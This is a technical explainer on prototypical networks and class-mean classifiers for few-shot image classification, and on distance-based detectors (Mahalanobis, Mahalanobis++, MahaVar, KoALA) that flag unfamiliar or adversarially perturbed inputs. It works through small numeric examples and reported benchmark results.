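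*A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (Hou and Sato, 2021) plots two-dimensional embeddings of CIFAR-10 from a prototypical network and an ordinary classifier. The prototypical network's embeddings lie close to their class centres, whereas the ordinary classifier's stretch outwards from the origin. But a prototypical network's class probabilities are no better than ordinary softmax scores for detecting drift. For example, the input at (2.5, 1.5) gets 88% for class A although it is far from both classes.

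### Why the prototype is a mean

Averaging gives the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support examples. To prove it, let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the embeddings, $m$ their mean and $c$ any other candidate. Writing $z_i-c$ as $(z_i-m)+(m-c)$ and expanding gives

$$\sum_i\|z_i-c\|^2 = \sum_i\|z_i-m\|^2 + 2(m-c)^\top\sum_i(z_i-m) + n\|m-c\|^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The first term does not depend on $c$, and the last is positive unless $c=m$. For class A in the running example, the total is 4 when $c$ is the mean (5,1), and 4 + 4×1 = 8 when $c$ is (4,1), one unit away.

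The same result holds for a whole family of distances, the Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex, differentiable function $\varphi$ and measures how far $\varphi$ lies above its tangent at $c$:

$$d_\varphi(z,c) = \varphi(z)-\varphi(c)-(z-c)^\top\nabla\varphi(c)$$

The Bregman divergence $d_\varphi$ is squared Euclidean distance when $\varphi(z)=\|z\|^2$ and squared Mahalanobis distance when $\varphi(z)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$. Substituting the definition shows that the total divergence of $n$ points from $c$ exceeds their total from the mean $m$ by exactly $n\,d_\varphi(m,c)$. This is never negative, so the mean is the best single representative under any of these distances. Each distance also corresponds to an assumption about the shape of the classes, such as spherical Gaussian clusters of equal size for squared Euclidean distance.

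Cosine distance is not a Bregman divergence, and the plain mean is generally not the best prototype for it. Scaling each embedding to unit length before averaging, then scaling the mean to unit length, fixes this. The total cosine similarity between a unit vector $u$ and the scaled embeddings $\hat z_i$ is $u^\top\sum_i\hat z_i$, which is largest when $u$ points in the direction of their sum.

### The equivalent linear classifier

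With squared Euclidean distance, the nearest-prototype rule is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come directly from the prototypes. Leaving out the term $\|h\|^2$, which all classes share, reduces the negative distance to the score

$$s_c = w_c^\top h + b_c,\qquad w_c = 2\mu_c,\qquad b_c = -\|\mu_c\|^2$$

For the input at (2.5, 1.5), class A scores 2×(5×2.5 + 1×1.5) − 26 = 2, and class B scores 2×(1×2.5 + 4×1.5) − 17 = 0. The scores differ by 2, the same amount as the squared distances. Snell and colleagues argue that a linear rule is enough because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task needs. They also tried learning a separate variance for each dimension of each class, but this did not improve the results.

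The bias $-\|\mu_c\|^2$ favours classes with short prototypes, which is a problem if length is unrelated to class. *Reconciliation of Pre-trained Models and Prototypical Neural Networks* (Huang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case in named entity recognition, the task of marking words as people, places and so on. In the language models they used, the length of a word's embedding varies with how common the word is, so the bias partly reflects word frequency. The average prototype lengths of the classes ranged from 7.25 to 17.13 before training but only from 14.00 to 15.25 afterwards, which suggests that the differences had not been useful. Huang and colleagues scale the prototypes to unit length, which makes all the biases equal, and leave the queries unscaled.

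### The 2017 results

Snell and colleagues tested their method on miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. They trained on 64 classes, used 16 to tune the settings and tested on the remaining 20. Their encoder was a small network with four convolutional blocks. On 5-way tasks it classified 49.42% of queries correctly with one example per class and 68.20% with five. Matching networks, an earlier method that compares each query with every support example individually, had reached 43.56% and 55.31% at best.

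With a single example per class, the prototype is that example, so the two methods make the same decisions if they share an encoder and a distance. The one-shot improvement must therefore come from the distance and the details of training. Snell and colleagues compared two distances using the same encoder. In one-shot training with 20 classes per episode, accuracy was 43.63% with cosine distance and 49.17% with squared Euclidean distance. The gap was much larger with five examples per class, where cosine distance gave 51.48% and squared Euclidean distance gave 68.20%.

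The number of classes per training episode also affected accuracy. For one-shot tasks, accuracy rose from 46.14% with five classes per episode to 49.42% with 30, although every test task had five. Snell and colleagues suggest that harder episodes force the encoder to make finer distinctions. For five-shot tasks, 20 classes worked best, slightly better than 30. The number of shots in training, however, should match the test. An encoder trained on five-shot episodes with 20 classes scored 43.57% on one-shot tasks, five points less than one trained on one-shot episodes.

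Such figures overstate the accuracy to expect where data are scarce. The test classes of miniImageNet are new to the encoder, but their photographs come from the same collection as those of the training classes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured the effect on eight datasets with prototypical networks and two other methods. Pretraining on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no pretraining, while pretraining on a different kind of image raised it by 23.75 points. Someone working with a rare kind of image, such as an unusual medical scan, would not get the extra 9.66 points.

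### What metric-learning losses pull and push

Prototypical networks are a metric learning method, meaning they train an embedding so that distances reflect class membership. Older metric learning methods compare individual examples with each other rather than with class prototypes, so they arrange the classes differently.

Neighbourhood components analysis uses almost the same softmax, but over individual training points instead of class prototypes. For each training point, it selects another at random, with a probability that falls as the squared distance between them grows. Training maximises the chance that the two share a class. This pulls a point mainly towards members of its class that are already near, and pushes it away from nearby points of other classes. The original version learns a linear map. A later version uses a neural network, and Snell and colleagues consider it the most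 similar method to theirs. The main difference is that a prototypical network compares a query with one point per class and need not keep the support set.

Large-margin nearest neighbour begins by choosing a few neighbours of the same class for each point. Training pulls these neighbours closer and pushes away any point of another class that is closer than they are, or farther by less than a set margin. Points of other classes beyond that margin have no effect, and neither do members of the same class that were not chosen.

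The triplet loss applies a similar idea to three examples at a time. FaceNet, a face recognition system that Google researchers published in 2015, is the best-known use. It takes a photograph of one person as the anchor $a$, another photograph of that person as the positive $p$, and a photograph of somebody else as the negative $n$. For their embeddings $h_a$, $h_p$ and $h_n$, which FaceNet scales to unit length, the loss is

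$$\max\big(0,\ \|h_a-h_p\|^2-\|h_a-h_n\|^2+\alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the margin. It pulls the positive towards the anchor and pushes the negative away until the negative is further off by at least $\alpha$. In the running example, take (4,1) as the anchor, (5,2) as the positive and (1,2) as the negative. Their squared distances from the anchor are 2 and 10, so with a margin of 1 the loss is already zero and this triplet teaches the network nothing. Much of the work in triplet training lies in finding triplets that still violate the margin.

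The training loss affects whether the mean of a class's embeddings will be a good prototype. Neighbourhood components analysis and large-margin nearest neighbour can leave a class in several separate groups, as long as each point has neighbours of its own class. A prototypical network represents each class by a single mean during training, so its loss directly favours bringing the groups together.

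### Class means on frozen pretrained models

Researchers soon found that class means work well without training in episodes. In *SimpleShot*, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary classifiers on the miniImageNet training classes and removed the heads. They subtracted the mean embedding of the training classes from each embedding, scaled the result to unit length and applied the nearest-prototype rule. Their best network scored 64.29% with one shot and 81.50% with five. Hou and Sato compared the two approaches using a ResNet-12 encoder for both. With one shot, the prototypical network reached 53.48%, and class means from an ordinary classifier reached 59.60% after scaling to unit length.

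The usual practice today is to freeze a large pretrained encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged for the new task. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) describes class means in this setting as "remarkably effective" for few-shot classification. They are still a strong baseline, but no longer the best choice when only accuracy matters.

*RepICL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It combined 62 pretrained encoders with 59 datasets of text, images and audio to make 1,218 tasks, and ran 1,000 five-way, five-shot trials on each. Logistic regression, fitted to the 25 support examples in each trial, beat class means in all 12 groups of tasks, by 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting the mean before scaling to unit length, as in *SimpleShot*, gained less than one point. Older few-shot methods could beat logistic regression on embeddings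 from convolutional networks, but not on those from other kinds of encoder.

Class means and logistic regression both produce linear classifiers. Class means fix the weights at $2\mu_c$, whereas logistic regression fits weights to separate the support examples, so it can give less importance to directions in which embeddings vary for reasons unrelated to class. However, adding a class requires refitting the logistic regression.

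Liu and colleagues also checked how often five examples give a misleading mean. With five-example prototypes, the correct prototype was nearest for 63.7% of queries. Recomputing the prototypes from all the other labelled examples in the trial, about three times as many, raised this only to about 67%. Estimation error therefore explains a small part of the failures. For most of the rest, the query's embedding is actually closer to another class's mean.

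Their own method suggests that the weakness lies in the embeddings rather than in averaging. It rotates and rescales the embeddings of each trial so that they vary equally in every retained direction, then passes them through a network trained on many other few-shot tasks. It averages the outputs of each class and compares queries with these averages by cosine similarity. The method beat logistic regression in all 12 groups, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Rescaling alone made logistic regression slightly worse.

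### Cosine similarity or Euclidean distance

The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), which covers medical imaging, lists both measures as common choices, with cosine similarity favoured when embeddings have unit length. A typical recent example is *Cross-polarization pairing for label-free few-shot thin-section classification* (2026), which identifies rock types from microscope images. It scales embeddings and their means to unit length and divides the cosine similarities by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax.

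The lack of that temperature may partly explain why cosine distance did poorly in 2017. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, and Snell and colleagues did not scale it before the softmax. Even if a query coincides with its own prototype and points directly away from the other four, the probability of the correct class is only $1/(1+4e^{-2})$, or 65%. With 20 classes it is 28%. The loss therefore stays high even for queries that the network classifies perfectly. Dividing the distances by 0.1 raises the maximum probability to almost 100% in both cases.

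There is a strong case for scaling embeddings to unit length when a frozen encoder comes from ordinary classifier training. Such training spreads each class along a ray from the origin, so a prototype made from one example can have the right direction but the wrong length. Suppose the only support example of class A is (10,2), which points the same way as A's true mean of (5,1) but is twice as long. An input at (5,1) has a squared distance of 26 from this prototype and 25 from B's prototype at (1,4), so Euclidean distance assigns it to B. Cosine similarity assigns it to A, because its similarity is 1.00 to A's prototype and 0.43 to B's.

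Hou and Sato proved a bound on the error of the nearest-prototype rule that grows with the variance of the embeddings' squared length. The variance term is divided by the number of shots, which suggests that scaling embeddings to unit length should matter less as examples accumulate. Their miniImageNet results were consistent with this, as scaling raised accuracy from 46.36% to 59.60% with one shot, but only from 73.97% to 77.12% with five. Wang and colleagues found that scaling alone did not help an encoder trained as a prototypical network, with one-shot accuracy of 49.56% before and 49.55% after, apparently because training with Euclidean distance had already made the lengths harmless.

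The evidence is different when part of the network still has to be trained. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) trained a two-layer network on top of a frozen encoder for few-shot classification. With the image encoder of CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space, accuracy was 69.02% with cosine similarity, 72.45% with Euclidean distance, and 73.10% when only the prototypes were scaled to unit length. The order was the same with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, at 86.01%, 88.54% and 90.17%.

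The best-performing variant, which Huang and colleagues had already used for words, ranks the classes for a given query exactly as cosine similarity does, because the query's length multiplies every score equally. Its advantage must therefore come from training, where a longer query produces a sharper softmax and a different gradient. Cosine similarity is a sensible default for frozen embeddings, especially with very few examples, but there is no general reason to train with it.

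### Prototypes made from descriptions

A prototype can also come from a description of the class, which allows classification with no labelled examples, known as zero-shot classification. Snell and colleagues tried this on photographs of 200 bird species, each described by 312 attributes such as colours and feather patterns. They trained two linear maps in episodes, one for the attributes and one for image embeddings, to place both in the same 1,024-dimensional space. The mapped attributes served as prototypes, scaled to unit length because they came from a different kind of data than the images. On 50 species left out of training, the method classified 54.6% of images correctly, against 50.9% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

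CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, replaces the attribute lists with ordinary language. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together on pairs of images and captions. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. To build a classifier, one puts each class name into a prompt such as "A photo of a dog" and uses the prompt's text embedding as the class prototype (*Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, 2025). *LE-GDA* (2026) gives the score of class $c$ as $100\,\hat h^\top t_c$, where $\hat h$ is the image embedding and $t_c$ the text embedding, both of unit length. The factor of 100 amplifies small differences in similarity. With two classes, cosine similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 become scores of 25 and 22, which give the first class a probability of 95%.

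When a few labelled images are available as well, one can average the two kinds of evidence. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, work out how much the name should count. They assume that images scatter around the true class mean with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, and that the text embedding misses it with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance. With $n$ images whose average is $\bar x_c$, the prototype is a blend in which the name has a share $s$:

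$$\hat\mu_c = (1-s)\,\bar x_c + s\,t_c,\qquad s=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of $\sigma^2$ to $\tau^2$, and the class name is worth $\kappa$ extra labelled images. Bensaid and colleagues measured $\kappa$ at about 4 to 8 for models trained like CLIP. At $\kappa=4$, the name gets 80% of the weight in the prototype with one image and 20% with sixteen. The name is more useful when the images in a class are scattered, because each image then gives a less precise estimate of the class mean.

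Their experiments on 11 image datasets show the same shift from names to examples. DINOv3, an encoder without text, reached 62.0% with one labelled image per class and 86.2% with sixteen, using a linear classifier. PE-Core-L, a newer and larger model of the CLIP type, reached 83.8% from class names alone, compared with 65.3% for CLIP. Adding labelled images raised PE-Core-L to 87.1% with one per class and 91.4% with sixteen. The last two figures come from logistic regression that treats each class name as an additional training example, not from plain averages. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from the better encoder.

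The formula treats the error between text embeddings and their class means as random, but part of it is systematic. Text and images occupy different regions of the shared space, so even a correct caption lies some distance from its image. Bensaid and colleagues remove this offset by subtracting the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average text embedding from the class-name embeddings. CLIP can rank classes without this step, because the ranking depends only on differences between similarities. A defence must allow for the offset if it measures how far an image lies from its text prototype, or moves an attacked image back towards it, because clean images are also far from the text.

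## Flagging inputs that lie far from their class prototype

A softmax over squared Euclidean distances gives the input at (2.5, 1.5) an 88% probability of belonging to class A, but its squared Mahalanobis distances to both classes are unusually large (12.7 to A and 9.5 to B). For a two-dimensional Gaussian class with a known mean and covariance, the share of members with a squared distance above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so 5% of members lie beyond 5.99 and fewer than 1% lie beyond 9.5. A detector with a threshold of 5.99 would flag the input because both distances exceed the threshold.

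### Setting the threshold

With $D$ numbers per embedding, the squared distances of a Gaussian class follow a chi-squared distribution with a mean of $D$. For 512 numbers, the 95% limit is about 566, only 11% above the mean, so small errors in the estimated spread greatly change how many inputs exceed it. Embeddings of new images usually scatter more widely than those of training images. If their variance is 10% larger in every direction, about 46% of clean inputs exceed the limit, instead of 5%.

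A safer method sets the threshold using held-out clean inputs, which were not used to train the encoder or compute the prototypes. The detector measures each input's distance to its nearest prototype and sets the threshold so that 95% of these distances fall below it. This works whether or not the classes are Gaussian. With 19 held-out inputs, for example, the threshold is the largest of their distances. A new clean input's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of being the largest and causing a false alarm. This 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, and the rate for a particular set of 19 can be far from it. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points.

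The overall rate can hide large differences between classes. In the running example, class B varies more in the second coordinate than the pooled covariance allows for. If both classes were Gaussian with the variances found earlier, a threshold of 5.99 would reject about 2% of inputs from A and 10% of those from B. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class would even out these rates, but setting the thresholds requires enough held-out examples of every class.

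False alarms also outnumber genuine ones when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector flags 96% of abnormal inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of a million inputs, it correctly flags 960 and wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more abnormal inputs through. By the Gaussian formula, a threshold of 9.21 would flag 1% of normal inputs and still flag the input at (2.5, 1.5), while a threshold of 10.6 would flag only 0.5% of normal inputs but let that input through.

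### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard version of this detector comes from Lee and colleagues. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest prototype with its sign reversed, so that higher means more normal:

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

They justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to the softmax. If all classes are Gaussian, equally frequent and share one covariance, the logarithm of a class's density at $h$ is

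$$\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

plus terms that are the same for every class. This is linear in $h$, so the resulting class probabilities have the same form as those of an ordinary head with a softmax. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the embeddings of a trained softmax network might therefore be Gaussian. The converse does not follow, because other distributions also lead to linear scores. They also found that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the network's own head. But that only checks which class is nearest, whereas a threshold depends on how many normal inputs lie far from every class.

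The full detector adds two steps to the plain score. One alters the input slightly before scoring it. The detector computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\hat x = x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

To a first approximation, this step raises the score by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. It therefore helps detection if the scores of normal inputs rise more than those of abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues support the step with experiments but do not prove that this will happen.

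The other addition combines several layers. Each layer has its own class means and pooled covariance, computed from activations averaged over positions, and its own score. The detector adds these scores using weights from a logistic regression trained to separate normal from abnormal inputs. Early layers often separated the two better than the last layer. Combining layers takes more computation, because the detector repeats the pixel step for every layer.

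Lee and colleagues tested each addition on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the abnormal inputs. ODIN, an earlier method they compared against, also adjusts the input but scores it by its softmax probability.

| Score | Abnormal inputs rejected at 95% acceptance of normal ones | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
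| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with altered input | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The plain score was much worse than ODIN, so most of the detector's advantage came from the additions. The plain score requires only training data and a threshold, but the additions also need examples of abnormal inputs to set the step size and the layer weights. For the results in the table, Lee and colleagues tuned these settings on a validation set that included house numbers, the same kind of input the detector would have to reject.

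In practice, people rarely know in advance what abnormal inputs will look like. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with adversarial examples in place of house numbers. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's loss. The share of house numbers rejected fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 91.9% to 41.9% for one trained on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-10 network, the share of LSUN scene photographs rejected fell only from 98.9% to 98.1%.

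The same detector can also flag adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 network, when the detector was tuned and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was 99.94% for FGSM and 95.84% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small change. The AUROC was lowest, at 91.57%, for DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. When the detector was tuned on FGSM alone, its AUROC was 93.90% for Carlini–Wagner and 78.06% for DeepFool. None of these attacks is designed to reduce the distance that the detector measures, but an attacker who knows the prototypes can try to produce embeddings that resemble clean ones.

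Some flagged inputs belong to a new class worth adding. Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, then added the rest one at a time without retraining the encoder. On a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, Mahalanobis distance scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means and 32.7% for a softmax head retrained with a limited store of old examples.

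### Embedding length and Mahalanobis++

The plain detector's results on ImageNet vary widely between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compare two networks on NINCO, a test set of images from outside the ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and the other network, a vision transformer, 84.5%. When the detector was set to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B, but only 31.3% with the less accurate network.

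Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a sample's squared length stays close to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2$, because the random deviations of its coordinates largely average out. With 1,024 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the average length is about 32 and the standard deviation only about 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2-B's embeddings varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution, both between classes and within them.

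Suppose, for example, that the embeddings of one class have a typical length of 10 and scatter sideways with a standard deviation of 2. Those of another class have a length of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so both classes scatter equally in proportion to length. If the classes are equally frequent, the pooled variance is (4 + 0.16)/2 = 2.08, which gives a standard deviation of 1.44. The detector measures distance in units of this pooled standard deviation. A normal member of the long class that lies 4 units to the side of the class mean is 2 of that class's standard deviations away, but its score is 2.8. An abnormal input 1.4 units to the side of the short class's mean is 3.5 of that class's standard deviations away, but its score is only 1.0. The detector would therefore rank the abnormal input as more normal than the normal one.

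Scaling every embedding to unit length removes most of the discrepancy. Both classes then scatter by about 0.2, and the normal and abnormal inputs lie 1.9 and 2.9 standard deviations from their class prototypes. Müller and Hein apply this scaling, which requires no retraining, before computing the class means and covariance, and again to the embedding of each new input.

Scaling made the variances of SwinV2-B's classes more alike and the deviations from the class means closer to Gaussian. At 95% acceptance, the wrongly rejected normal images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 afterwards. On NINCO, the false-positive rate with SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

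The detector had been particularly weak on short embeddings. An all-black or single-colour image often produces weak activations, so its embedding is short and can appear close to a class mean. Müller and Hein tested the detector on 17 kinds of noise and artificial images like these, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of that kind. It failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2-B, and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained by the CLIP method. With unit-length embeddings, it passed all 17 tests with both models.

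Their main experiment covers 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of abnormal images. It also includes relative Mahalanobis distance, an alternative that Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021. This fits one more Gaussian to the whole dataset, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class:

$$d_{\text{rel}}^2(h) = \min_c d_M^2(h,\mu_c) - (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

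Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ are the mean and covariance of all the training embeddings. In the running example, the input at (2.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.2 from the overall Gaussian, so its relative distance is 9.5 − 1.2 = 8.3. The highest relative distance among the eight training embeddings is 1.3. The input therefore stands out more than it did with the plain distance, which was 9.5 for the input and at most 3.2 for the training embeddings.

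Subtracting one distance from the other largely cancels directions in which all classes have the same mean, because those directions add similar amounts to both distances. The method is intended for abnormal inputs that resemble the training data and vary in many of the same ways. But the cancelled directions can also help detect abnormal inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions, which did little to separate the CIFAR-10 classes, were better than higher-variance ones for detecting images of house numbers.

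The average false-positive rates over the 44 networks were as follows:

| Distance | Original embeddings | Unit-length embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Scaling helped the ordinary distance in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Their embedding lengths were already much as expected under a Gaussian, so there was little to correct. Subtracting the overall distance made little difference on average. The simplest alternative, the highest softmax probability, had an average false-positive rate of 52.7%.

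Even with a false-positive rate of 34.9%, the detector accepts more than a third of the abnormal images. The rate depends heavily on the network, and the best one reached 17.7%. Part of the remaining error comes from the test data, because most of these sets contain some objects that belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, whose makers removed such images, scaling lowered the average false-positive rate by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points over all five sets.

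### Distances to all the classes

The nearest prototype provides only one of the available distances. A normal input usually lies close to one class and far from the rest, whereas an abnormal one is often moderately far from all of them. *MahaVar* uses this pattern by adding the variance of the squared distances to the score:

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_M^2(\hat h,\mu_c) + \alpha\operatorname{Var}_c\big[d_M^2(\hat h,\mu_c)\big]$$

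Here $\hat h$ is the embedding scaled to unit length, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. The running example shows the effect even without scaling. The input at (2.5, 1.5) has squared distances of 12.7 and 9.5 to the two prototypes, with a variance of 2.6. The training embedding (4, 1) has squared distances of 2.0 and 25.2, with a variance of about 135, and no other training embedding has a lower variance.

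Variance alone is a poor score, because an input can be very far from every class and still be much further from some than from others. The point (15, −6.5) has squared distances of 245 to A and about 480 to B, so its variance is nearly 14,000. On ImageNet, variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.91% and a false-positive rate of 88.90%. Combining it with the nearest distance helped. Adding the variance to unit-length Mahalanobis distance lowered the average false-positive rate over three ImageNet networks from 47.42% to 44.74%.

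The average covers very different results for different kinds of abnormal input. The detector accepted 16.12% of photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but 75.87% of those from SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble ImageNet's. On CIFAR-10, the new method had a higher false-positive rate (45.56%) than the energy score (39.78%), which combines the network's class scores and uses no prototypes.

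The theoretical case for the variance term relies on neural collapse, in which each class forms a tight cluster and the class means are evenly spaced. Spacing $C$ means evenly requires at least $C-1$ dimensions. The ViT-B network in the experiments has only 768 embedding dimensions for 1,000 classes. Its AUROC improved by 0.30 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 points for the two networks with enough dimensions.

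*MahaVar* also proves that normal inputs have a higher variance than abnormal ones under certain conditions. Its main theorem requires an abnormal embedding to be almost perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, the cosine similarity to each mean must lie between about −0.03 and 0.03. Abnormal images that resemble a known class will probably fall outside this range, so the proof probably doesn't cover them, although they matter most. Another limitation is that the weight $\alpha$ was tuned on abnormal validation images, which gave values between 0.05 and 0.1. A ratio-based variant that needs no weight did slightly better in a test on one network, with a false-positive rate of 39.96% instead of 41.27%.

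No single score is best for every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on four image datasets, using networks trained with several loss functions. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest when the abnormal images resembled the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew less similar. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading methods mostly measured the error left after reconstructing an embedding from the main directions of variation in the training data.

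In the same comparison, simple scores based on class probabilities detected ordinary misclassifications best. A normal picture of a cat that looks rather like a dog may be close to the dog prototype, so a distance score would not flag it. A system that needs to catch both unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes may therefore need two scores.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new network. They measured the network's neural collapse in eight ways on the training data and used the results to shortlist detectors, without any abnormal images for that network. They trained this method on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. Its performance gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single detector. This comparison uses the best detector on each shortlist, which a user would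 still have to pick out.

### Comparing two distance measures

Another approach avoids a distance threshold. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, classify each input twice with the same prototypes but different distance measures, and flag it if the answers disagree. They first convert embeddings and prototypes to positive numbers that add up to 1. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a prototype $c$ and an embedding $p$:

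$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} c_i\log\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

The other, which they call an $L_0$ distance, counts the coordinates where the two differ substantially:

$$L_0(c,p) = \#\big\{i:\ |c_i-p_i| > \tau\,m(c,p)\big\}$$

Here $m(c,p)$ is the average absolute difference over all coordinates, and $\tau$ is 0.75 in the experiments. If both measures give the same class, the detector returns it. Otherwise it flags the input and returns no label. The idea is that an attacker with a limited amount of change can spread it over many coordinates or concentrate it in a few, but will find it hard to make both measures give the wrong class.

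The running example has too few coordinates to show this, since two pairs of numbers that each add up to 1 always differ equally in both places. Suppose instead that an input has the embedding (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20), and that two classes have these prototypes:

| Prototype | KL divergence | $L_0$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.02 | 4 |
| (0.48, 0.02, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.18 | 2 |

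The top prototype is the closest match by KL divergence and the bottom one is the closest by the count, so the detector flags the input. But the input differs from the top prototype by only 0.05 in each coordinate. Its count for that prototype is still the highest possible because the cut-off is relative to the average difference. The count therefore reflects how evenly a difference is spread, even when the difference is tiny.

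The method therefore needs an encoder trained for it. Li and Shoukry fine-tune the encoder on clean images so that each embedding is close to its own prototype under both measures and far from the others. Without fine-tuning, their ResNet-18 correctly classified only 5.26% of clean CIFAR-10 images after allowing for flags. Fine-tuning raised this to 74.48% in that test, and the values in their other tables reach about 95%.

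#### What the theorem guarantees

Li and Shoukry prove that an attack cannot make both measures choose the wrong class if certain conditions hold. The embeddings and prototypes must consist of positive numbers that add up to 1. Both measures must choose the correct class on the clean input. The attack may change the embedding by at most a fixed total length, and each coordinate by at most 3/16 of its original value. The prototypes of the correct and wrong classes must also differ by enough in at least one coordinate.

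The argument is about how an attacker uses up the permitted change. To alter the KL choice, the change must go far enough in the direction from the correct prototype to the wrong one. To alter the count, it must move at least a certain number of coordinates, each by at least a certain amount. If the gap between the prototypes is large enough, an attacker who alters the count has too little of the permitted change left to alter the KL choice.

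The theorem limits the change in the embedding, but an attacker's budget limits the change in the input. Using a budget of 2/255 per pixel value to limit how far the embedding can move requires a Lipschitz bound on the encoder, which Li and Shoukry do not calculate. Their proof also finds a suitable $\tau$ for a given input and pair of classes, whereas the detector uses the same $\tau$ for all inputs and classes.

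The proof also wrongly assumes that the error from replacing a logarithm with a straight-line approximation always favours the defender. The error does so in coordinates where the wrong prototype is larger than the correct one, but it can favour the attacker where the wrong prototype is smaller. Within the permitted change of 3/16, the approximation can understate a coordinate's effect by about 11%. The theorem therefore does not follow as written, though a larger required gap might repair the argument.

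#### Results against attacks

In the first experiment, Li and Shoukry attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to increase the loss. At a budget of 2/255, 3,345 images met the theorem's conditions, and the detector correctly handled both the clean and attacked versions of all of them. Its recall on the other 1,655 was 42%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with CLIP as the encoder and text prompts as prototypes, 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions.

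On CIFAR-10, the headline results are a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.96 and a recall (the share of attacks handled successfully) of 0.97. These come from KoALA+, an extended version that adds coordinates encoding the class number and uses cosine similarity as a further measure. The original detector had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.81. On Tiny-ImageNet, the headline precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.94 come from different versions. KoALA+ had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.88, while the version with a recall of 0.94 had a precision of 0.68.

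In these recall figures, an attack counts as handled if the detector flags it or the network still classifies the image correctly. This is reasonable for judging the whole system, but it gives higher figures than counting flags alone. In a separate table of detection rates, the original detector caught 64–66% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack, and KoALA+ caught 69–74%.

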